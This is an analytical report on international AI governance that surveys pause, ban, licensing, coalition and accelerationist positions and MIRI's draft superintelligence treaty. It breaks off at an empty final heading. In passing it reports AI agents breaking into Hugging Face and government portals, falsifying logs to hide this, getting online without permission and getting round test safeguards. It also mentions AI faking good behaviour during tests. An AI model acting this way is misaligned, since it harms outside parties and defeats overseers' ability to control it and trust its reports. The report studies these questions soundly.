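# Positions on international AI governance, from pause advocates to accelerationists

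## What international AI governance is and where it stands at the end of 2026

International AI governance is the collection of rules, institutions and understandings between states that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Its loosest form is officials in different countries telling each other about accidents, and its strictest would be a treaty with inspectors. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, lists the usual tasks: building a shared scientific understanding of AI, setting standards, spreading the benefits to poorer countries, and protecting collective security. It predicted that several overlapping institutions with different members would take up these tasks, rather than a single world body, and so far that has been the case.

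Governments, companies, campaigners and scholars disagree about how much international AI governance the world needs. They argue mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and much of the argument depends on how companies make those models.

### How companies make frontier models, and what governments can see

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a training run sets them. The developer's computers work through trillions of fragments of text, code and images, predicting the next fragment each time and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. In a second phase, the developer shapes the model's behaviour, partly by rewarding it for completing tasks. Many recent models can work as agents, which browse the web, write and run code, and operate other systems with little supervision.

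Training a frontier AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A training run occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, for weeks or months, in data centres that draw as much electricity as a city. Few companies can pay for that or hire the experts needed. Most of those that can are American or Chinese, and The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* calls the United States and China the two dominant players. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the United States keeps an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

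A government trying to find out who is training a powerful model can track chips more easily than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy and leave little trace. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest circuits. Sellers can count chips, and satellites can photograph the buildings that house them. This is why the United States has since 2022 limited, with varying strictness, which chips China may buy, and why many proposed rules apply only above a compute threshold, a set amount of training calculation. The European Union's AI Act, in its 2024 text, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

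Controlling chips is a good way to govern the training of AI models, but it works poorly after training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run a trained model on far fewer chips than its training took, and some developers publish their weights. Chip counts also miss smuggled chips, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions scrutiny in November 2026 over alleged smuggling of top-end AI chips.

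### Four harms

The most familiar risk is misuse, in which a person uses AI to hurt others. According to *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, US security companies have said that users can trick the Kimi models of Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, into giving out recipes for biological weapons. Someone with a recipe would still have to make the weapon, and these are US companies judging a Chinese product, but the worry applies to models from any country.

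Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported. That is an example of a system acting against human intentions, while the fear that nobody could stop a system concerns more capable successors. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in July that science cannot currently rule out catastrophic harm, whether caused by AI on its own or by malicious users.

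AI could also help start a war between states. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked what would happen if AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He wrote that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

The fourth harm is concentration of power. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, described the problem for a small state. She said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government needs an emergency switch for the AI systems it buys, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte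 der Menschheit*.

Measures against one harm can worsen another. A single, heavily guarded project under one government would make misuse easier to police but would concentrate power further. AI policy also covers harms beyond these four. Some experts hold that alarm about catastrophe draws attention away from discriminatory algorithms, deepfakes and market concentration, a view the Hungarian business site Portfolio describes in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

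### What exists, and whom it binds

The binding law with the widest effect abroad is the EU's AI Act, which is a regional law rather than an international agreement. It applies to every developer of general-purpose models that operates in the single market, wherever its headquarters are. Developers must document their models for regulators, keep a copyright policy and publish summaries of their training content, and fines are a percentage of worldwide turnover, according to *EU's AI Act goes live* (Business Today). An American or Chinese company must therefore comply or give up European customers. The Act has much less power over models that foreign companies use only internally. Even so, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that it was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report,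 2026).

One AI treaty exists, but it is not in force. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature its Framework Convention on AI, which aims to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, none of which had ratified. Portfolio notes that signing still has some legal effect, because the Vienna Convention on the law of treaties requires signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's purpose. Parties have some choice over how they treat private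 companies. The EU will apply the convention to them through the AI Act, Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to them, and Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

The United Nations has two new bodies on AI, and neither can bind states. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). It first met in March 2026, released a preliminary report on 1 July and a first thematic brief on 21 September, and met again in November. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting under General Assembly Resolution 79/325, which states adopted by consensus. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog EJIL: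 Talk!, reports that the first session, in Geneva on 6–7 July, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, and that the next is due in New York in May 2027.

The summit series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries commissioned an expert report on the state of AI science. Meetings followed in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). The summits have produced political statements and voluntary promises by companies, none of which have legal force. The best known of those promises are the Frontier Safety Commitments, made around the Seoul meeting. In the same period, national AI safety institutes, which are government teams that test models and compare methods, formed a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network does technical work and cannot give companies orders.

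Nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands published it as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and classed it as a diplomatic statement. It is separate from the statement from the 2025 summit in the same city. The developers who signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, commit to mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. That goes further than most earlier promises, but the text names no penalty for breaking this commitment. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or xAI. Two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 leaders and 11 AI executives in what he called the Paris Call for AI Security, apparently the same initiative.

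On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a summit in Bridgetown, where Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk within a year. Before the summit, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the proposal as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Gill argued for it by pointing to a gap in capacity, with 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to the framework.

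### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

The dispute sharpened after a series of security incidents in 2026. In one, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in happened during a safety exercise, and the agents tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA.

The break-in happened during a test, so it is weak evidence about how such agents behave in ordinary use. It is still troubling, because the test did not contain the agents, they acted in large numbers, and the victim was an outside company.

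OpenAI's agents also got into the Australian government portal and several US government web pages, and similar reports about other laboratories followed, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. In October a security team reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had sought information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged unintended browsing, denied deliberate targeting and attributed the activity to tests of other companies' models, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times. In the same report, US security companies say that Moonshot AI's Kimi models found ways to get online when they should not have. Most publicly known cases are American, but that may partly be because Chinese laboratories disclose less. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told AFP that Chinese laboratories are afraid of revealing things that might hurt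 their reputation.

Governments began to respond in September. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cites AI systems getting round the safeguards of their own tests. Twenty-two political leaders had endorsed it at the launch, but those of the United States, China, Britain and France had not (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had endorsed the call, which is not binding. In the week of the launch, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Large US developers then signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures,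 which has no formal enforcement mechanism.

About 400 scientists from 34 countries said on 13 October that voluntary commitments were not enough. They called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, and for developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, according to Report. In Shenzhen in November, President Donald Trump said that AI needed care but that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja.

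### What counts as a position

In this report, a position is a view on what states should do together about AI. It has a goal, an instrument, and conditions under which the instrument applies. For example, the goal of the Finnish–Norwegian call is to keep AI under human control. Its instrument is a possible international institution that would set standards and enable verification, meaning the checks by which one party confirms that another is keeping an agreement. The institution would convene states on the condition that AI passes certain capability thresholds, which the call does not specify.

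A forecast is a claim about what states will do. Chan made one when he told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and a campaigner can accept his estimate and still want the treaty. People often confuse forecasts with positions because a treaty's unlikelihood is also a reason to prefer another instrument. The forecast is then a premise in an argument for a position, and one can test it like any other premise.

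Supporters of a pause want states to stop the training of more capable models until a set date or condition. Others want a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. A milder proposal, pacing, would slow development without stopping it. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Another camp wants an international agency with inspection and licensing powers. In Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared his proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation. Defenders of UN governance want every country to take part, including the many that build no frontier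 models.

Coalition supporters want allied states to share benefits and rules among themselves and withhold them from outsiders. In the version that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named the "entente" in 2024, democracies first gain a decisive lead and then offer others a share on their terms. Advocates of a national project want a state to lead or direct the effort to build the most advanced AI before its rivals do. Theorists of mutual deterrence think rival states can deter each other from seeking dominance because each could sabotage the other's attempt. Accelerationists regard faster development as good in itself and restraint as the greater danger. The sovereignty-first view, that AI rules belong to national governments alone, differs from accelerationism because its supporters may want those rules to be strict. Holders of conditional positions would build the means to monitor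 and restrict AI now but make the limits binding only if a stated capability or event appears.

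## The questions that separate the positions

People with similar fears about AI often want opposite things from governments, so fear alone doesn't explain their positions. People often arrange these positions along one line, from pausing AI development to accelerating it, but that leaves out the other reasons they disagree.

At the UN Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired it, said that AI capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua). Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks meant, first of all, making sure that humans control what AI does. Barrot concluded that states should write common rules within the UN framework, while the Russian deputy ambassador concluded that each state should set its own controls.

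Yoshua Bengio, of the UN's scientific panel, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both warned the UN Security Council about misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio called for licensing frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Amodei asked for narrower agreements, and two years earlier he had proposed the entente of democracies. Neither man quantified the danger in his reported remarks, so they may agree on the kind of risk but not its size.

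People who agree on the size of the risk can still disagree about what to do. Suppose two officials both think there is a 10% chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and disagree only about whether inspectors would catch a secret training run. One believes they would, so she wants a treaty. The other believes they would miss it, so he wants to build first. He thinks a treaty would stop his own country but not its rival, which would leave the danger in place and give the rival the technology.

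People with very different fears about AI can also support the same policy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes an "off switch", the capacity to halt frontier AI development on demand. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, expect superintelligence built soon to lead to human extinction by default. But they argue that the off switch would also serve people who doubt this but worry about terrorism or instability between states.

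### Five questions

*How large is the risk, and of which kind?* People disagree about how likely AI is to cause harm, how bad the harm would be, and which of the four harms to worry about most: misuse, loss of control, war or concentration of power. Someone who mainly fears bioterrorism will want few developers with tight security, while someone who mainly fears concentrated power will want many developers.

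*Which institution should make the rules?* A person's answer is the body they would allow to bind their own side, even against its wishes, which could be the UN or another world body, a group of allies, their own state, the companies, or nobody. A person can find an institution useful without accepting its authority. For example, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that it should concentrate on sharing best practices and not set up a global regulatory scheme, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express.

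*Can a state trust its rivals, or at least check on them?* A state that trusts a rival expects it to keep a promise when nobody is watching. Without that trust, a state may still expect to discover a breach early enough to respond, by checking. Enemies can sign arms control treaties because checking can replace trust. Someone who thinks neither is possible may still believe that deterrence can work.

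*Who may hold decisive power?* Decisive power is an advantage so great that nobody else could resist its holder. Some people would accept their own state or a group of democracies having it, while others would not accept anyone having it. MIRI's *Summary* of Barnett and Scher's paper, from April 2026, argues that even a state that won the AI race would lose this power to advanced AI systems, which would have goals of their own. The question also applies to restraint, since MIRI concedes that any coordinated limit on AI leaves fewer parties in control of it.

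*When should states act?* States have to decide when to build the means of control, such as inspectors and legal powers, and when to make limits binding. A person can want the first now and the second only after a triggering event. Waiting is risky because, as MIRI points out, the infrastructure could take years to build, and a disaster too large to recover from might come without a smaller one as warning.

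### What earlier classifications capture

In 2024 AI safety researchers described three strategies for Western governments and the people who try to influence them. Under cooperative development, national laws and international agreements help trustworthy developers stay ahead, and those developers use their systems to defend against dangerous ones. Under strategic advantage, the United States or an alliance nationalises AI companies, formally or in effect, and races for a dominant position. A global moratorium slows or stops frontier development above a certain capability level to allow time for safety research. Barnett and Scher count this analysis among the work closest to their own.

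The researchers chose between the strategies based on the difficulty of alignment and the time left until transformative AI. Alignment is the problem of making powerful AI systems act as people intend, and their scale for its difficulty runs from present methods being enough to no method working. They define transformative AI as systems that could fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

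If transformative AI is more than about 20 years away, they favour cooperative development however hard alignment is, because cooperation has time to work. If it is closer and alignment is very hard, they favour a moratorium, since it would not matter who won the race. They think strategic advantage looks best when transformative AI is less than about five years away and alignment is easy or moderately hard, because rivals have strong reasons to break agreements and a dominant power could hold back misuse. If only two or three years remain, they think a moratorium may be necessary even with easier alignment, because societies could not adapt to the misuse and upheaval in time. Between five and 20 years, they think cooperative development can work, but moderately hard alignment calls for stricter oversight, since AI systems might fake good behaviour during tests.

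The strategies also differ in how easily a government could later change course. Cooperative development leaves it free to switch to racing for advantage or to a moratorium. A state that has raced for advantage will struggle to win back its rivals' cooperation. A moratorium could later give way to cooperative development, but if chips kept improving during it, AI could advance suddenly once the limits ended.

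The grid covers timing and the size of one risk. The researchers assume that good-faith dealings with China are possible and, for the sake of the exercise, that the reader starts out indifferent between the strategies. The two officials above could therefore fall in the same square and still disagree. The grid has no square for someone who thinks the danger is small, or for a government without frontier companies.

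Barnett and Scher instead start from four trajectories. In the first, states build the off switch and later use it to halt AI development worldwide until the field has good reason to think it can resume safely. In the second, the United States runs a national project to reach superintelligence first and control its development everywhere. In the third, called light touch, governments leave most decisions to companies, roughly as they do now. In the fourth, states keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. Barnett and Scher then rate each trajectory against four catastrophes. Lock-in, the one that corresponds to concentration of power, means that harmful values or an authoritarian regime becomes permanent.

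| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the judgement of an institute that favours the halt, and Barnett and Scher attach no probabilities to them. The low scores for the halt also assume that it is in place and holds. A halt that one large state ignored would score worse on war and loss of control. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving a halt separately, as a drawback, along with the delay to AI's benefits. In 2026 MIRI judged the halt's risk of lock-in "relatively low", provided that states built the off switch together and no country had already won a decisive lead.

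The table separates kinds of risk that the 2024 grid mostly combines. A national project scores well on misuse and badly on everything else, so its appeal depends on which risk a person fears most. But the rows are courses the world might take, seen mainly from a US perspective, rather than positions people hold. The light-touch row would have to include both accelerationists and governments that want strict rules of their own, and no row covers the UN or a club of allies.

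The two schemes also sort the same people differently. The 2024 researchers listed Anthropic and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, as supporters of cooperative development. Barnett and Scher base their national project partly on Amodei's writing, and they discuss Buterin's "defensive acceleration", heavy investment in technologies that protect against attack, under light touch. They warn that they may have misrepresented other people's views, but the schemes probably differ mainly because Amodei and Buterin each combine answers that both schemes assign to separate categories.

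Legal scholars have sorted institutions instead of strategies. Maas and Villalobos, in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and grouped them under seven models:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
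- joint international research
- distributing benefits or access

The UN's scientific panel belongs to the first model and its Global Dialogue to the second. Maas and Villalobos set aside three other approaches: passing national laws with effects abroad, such as the EU's AI Act; applying existing international law; and adapting existing organisations. They concede that recent trends push states towards the last two.

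Their list is the best of the three for describing what a proposed body would do. It is weaker for distinguishing people's positions, because one person can support five of the models at once. It also leaves out people who oppose all new bodies, and it doesn't cover whether a body should start work now or after a trigger.

### The positions on the five questions

The table below gives each position's usual answers. A question mark shows a doubtful entry.

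| Position | Risk: size and main kind | Who makes the rules | Rivals | Decisive power | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Very large; loss of control | States, by treaty | Can be checked | No one | Now, until a date or condition |
| Ban on superintelligence | Very large; loss of control | States, by treaty | Can be checked | No one | Before anyone reaches the banned level |
| Pacing | Large; loss of control, misuse | Companies and states (?) | Can be checked in part | Open | Now |
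| Inspecting and licensing agency | Large; misuse, loss of control | A world body | Can be checked | No state (?) | Now, above a threshold |
| UN governance | Moderate to large; concentration of power, misuse | The UN | Open to persuasion (?) | No state or company | Now |
| Coalition | Large; misuse, hostile states | Allies | Outsiders untrustworthy | The members (?) | Now |
| Entente | Large; autocracies' dominance, misuse | Democracies | Untrustworthy until they accept terms | Democracies | Before rivals catch up |
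| National project | Large; a rival's dominance | One's own state | Neither trust nor checks | One's own state | Now |
| Mutual deterrence | Large; war, a rival's dominance | No one above the state | Watched and threatened | No one | When a rival nears dominance |
| Accelerationism | Small; too much restraint | Companies and markets | Varies (?) | No one (?) | After harm, if at all |
| Sovereignty-first | Any | One's own state | Varies | No outside body | Each state decides |
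| Conditional | Uncertain, perhaps very large | States, with outside checks (?) | Can be checked once tools exist | Open | Build now, bind at a trigger |

It is uncertain who would make the rules for pacing, because a company can slow down alone, but an industry-wide slowdown needs rivals to agree or governments to compel them. An agency that could refuse licences to every developer would itself hold great power, and whether "no state" is the right entry depends on how much the agency's strongest members control it. The UN entry on rivals describes the existing bodies, which rely on discussion, though some supporters of UN governance also want verification.

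The answer "the members" fits the entente better than it fits milder coalitions, which can share benefits and safety rules without seeking a decisive lead. Some accelerationists want speed because China would otherwise win, and others would want it even if China did not exist. Accelerationists also tend to expect competition to spread power, but people who want speed may not share that forecast. The effect of a conditional position depends mainly on who declares that its trigger has occurred, and supporters disagree about who that should be.

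Pause and ban have the same entries in four of the five columns. They differ mainly in what they forbid and for how long, and this difference shows up only in the timing column. Two entries in the sovereignty-first row are almost empty. That position answers one question, and people can combine it with nearly any view of the danger.

### Eight speakers at the Security Council

The Council's session is a useful test because the speakers were not choosing from a list. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* reported that a European diplomat said beforehand that the key question was whether interacting algorithms could one day trigger a war. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported that the session ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of development.

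Kratsios is the easiest to place. His position is sovereignty-first, with some of the accelerationists' dislike of delay. He said that rapid progress was not a reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. These are separate positions on timing and institutions, and Russia's envoy shared only the second in his reported remarks. Kratsios also argued that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand, so governments should build expertise at home first. He offered allies a share in the benefits, but without the common rules that would make it a coalition. He called the technology "superintelligence", which Trump had made the official US term for AI the day before, and was not referring specifically to systems beyond human ability.

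Bengio belongs with supporters of a licensing agency. He said that no country alone could contain catastrophic misuse, concentration of power or loss of control. He also asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. It is unclear who would issue the licences. National regulators could do it under an agreed standard, which would need a much weaker world body than an international licensing office.

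Barrot fits the UN governance camp, and he shares the pacing camp's goal of keeping capabilities in step with control. He compared AI with the atom, which the international community also had to regulate, according to Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*. His government is harder to place. A day earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had called on countries to build an open-source frontier model together, so that none would depend on the United States or China, as The New Indian Express' *AI risks, Iran war to take center stage at UN* reported. That would spread power more widely, but it would also add another frontier developer whose models anyone could copy, which is hard to reconcile with the pacing camp's goal.

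Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that governments could not leave public protection to technology companies. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to push for common global standards. The G20 is a small group that includes rivals such as the United States, China and Russia, and the table has no row for that kind of body. UN governance is the nearest row, but many UN members have no seat in the G20.

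Fu Cong, China's ambassador, fits two rows of the table. He called AI a shared asset for humanity and asked for closer cooperation on regulation and emergencies, as supporters of UN governance do. He also said that every state has the right to choose its own AI technology, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай призова за развитие на изкуствения интелект в полза на човечеството*, and he attacked major powers that use a monopoly to keep their lead. The harm he stressed most was the concentration of power in a rival state. This argument also suits Chinese developers, who are winning users abroad partly on price. That is a reason to ask what limits China itself would accept, though it does not make his complaint false.

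Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and said that competing countries had cooperated over powerful technologies before, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. His position resembles a conditional one, but most conditional proposals restrict AI when a danger appears, whereas his test would allow it only once a company has shown it to be safe. Taken strictly, this is closer to a ban, and how strict it is depends on who judges the evidence. Altman said that accountable governments should shape the most important decisions, but he did not name a judge in his reported remarks.

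Amodei is hard to place because he had earlier advocated an entente, an alliance of democracies. At the Council he proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common tests, verification and incident reporting, and he said that Anthropic would slow down as far as safety required. This position combines pacing with a conditional programme. He and Altman both opposed concentrating AI in one company or one country, which is compatible with the entente because an alliance is neither. His appeal to everyone in the room to put aside their differences is harder to reconcile with it, since the room included Russia and China.

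Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is the hardest to place among these positions. He said his company had used AI to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and had relied on a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted. His view is closest to defensive acceleration, but his reported remarks do not propose anything for states to do together, so by the definition used here he took no position. His account is evidence that safety restrictions can hamper a victim as well as an attacker, but one incident cannot show how many attackers the same restrictions stop.

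## A global pause or a treaty ban on superintelligence

Supporters of a pause or a ban want states to stop the development of more capable AI, while most other camps want to supervise it, share it or win the race. Campaigners and reporters often use "pause", "ban" and "slowdown" interchangeably. These terms cover four separate demands, because there are two kinds of pause, and a government could accept one demand and refuse the rest.

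### Four demands

A timed pause stops training until a set date. In March 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", as quoted in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No major laboratory paused, and no government imposed one. A timed pause also ends on schedule even if no one has learned to build safer systems.

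A conditional pause lasts until its condition is met, so its strength depends on what the condition is and who decides that it has been met. Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop the construction of new data centres until legislation protects the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Congress could meet that condition with a weak law. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants the largest training runs to stop until developers know how to make the resulting systems safe, which is a harder condition to meet.

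An open-ended ban forbids a kind of system instead of stopping work for a period. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Andrea Miotti heads ControlAI, a campaign group whose 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. He also worked on a 2023 draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which drew on principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, want a permanent ban. MIRI wants one that could last for decades but would end once certain conditions hold. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence also proposed a conditional prohibition.

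Pacing means slowing development without stopping it. Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" in his last General Assembly address as Secretary-General, and some AI companies proposed slowdowns in September and November 2026. People who want a halt reply that slowing down leads to the same outcome. Sanders compared AI development to driving towards a cliff, where "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

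The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, is harder to classify. It organised both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, but the measures its president proposes in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) are, taken by themselves, a licensing regime with a ban on certain capabilities. Aguirre welcomes pacing but asks for licences before development and before release, criminal liability for executives, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. He would halt only the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

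Suppose a company wants to train a model ten times larger than any before, and nobody expects it to be superintelligent. Either kind of pause would make the company wait, while pacing would let it go ahead later or in smaller steps. A ban that covered only superintelligence would let it start at once, and if the forecast was wrong, the company could build a superintelligence despite the ban. This is why the detailed proposals for a ban also limit training.

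### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all at MIRI, drafted such a ban article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Two of the four, Scher and Barnett, also wrote the paper on the off switch. They call their numbers best guesses and concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

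Parties to the treaty would promise not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone in their territory from building it. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so they would presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

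The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work. That body's head could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
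|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions such as medical technology |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so their ban limits training compute instead. It starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk and less than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more compute than the ban would allow. People could keep using those models, but the ban would limit further training of them, because developers have published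 the weights of many and nobody can recall them.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups, and would update the register every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres would stay where they are.

The number 16 is based on how much computation that many H100s can do. At half capacity, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. An undeclared cluster of this size could therefore reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for a banned model. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

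Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and reruns of declared jobs to check what the chips in declared facilities are doing. Training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables could block training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors could not tell whether chips were training a model or running one, the owners would have to switch them off. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and parties would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement.

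The draft's most unusual article restricts research. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, according to the estimate the draft uses. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. The draft therefore bans or controls work on more efficient general-purpose training, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they work.

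A party that suspected a secret project could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to an undeclared site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's information, promising asylum to whistleblowers, and leaving each country free to use its own spies and satellites.

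Countries that never signed would face pressure too. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council would normally come first. As a last resort, a party could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. It would have to state its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had gone, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies to armed attacks, and training a model is not obviously one. The promise not to retaliate also would not bind the state under attack, because it would not have signed the treaty.

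A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards. These terms are much stricter than those of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left before building its bomb.

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years, experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse. The first superintelligence might then come from a single project under global monitoring. They leave the details open. Since amendments need consensus in the Council, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other thought it was no longer needed.

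### The pause button

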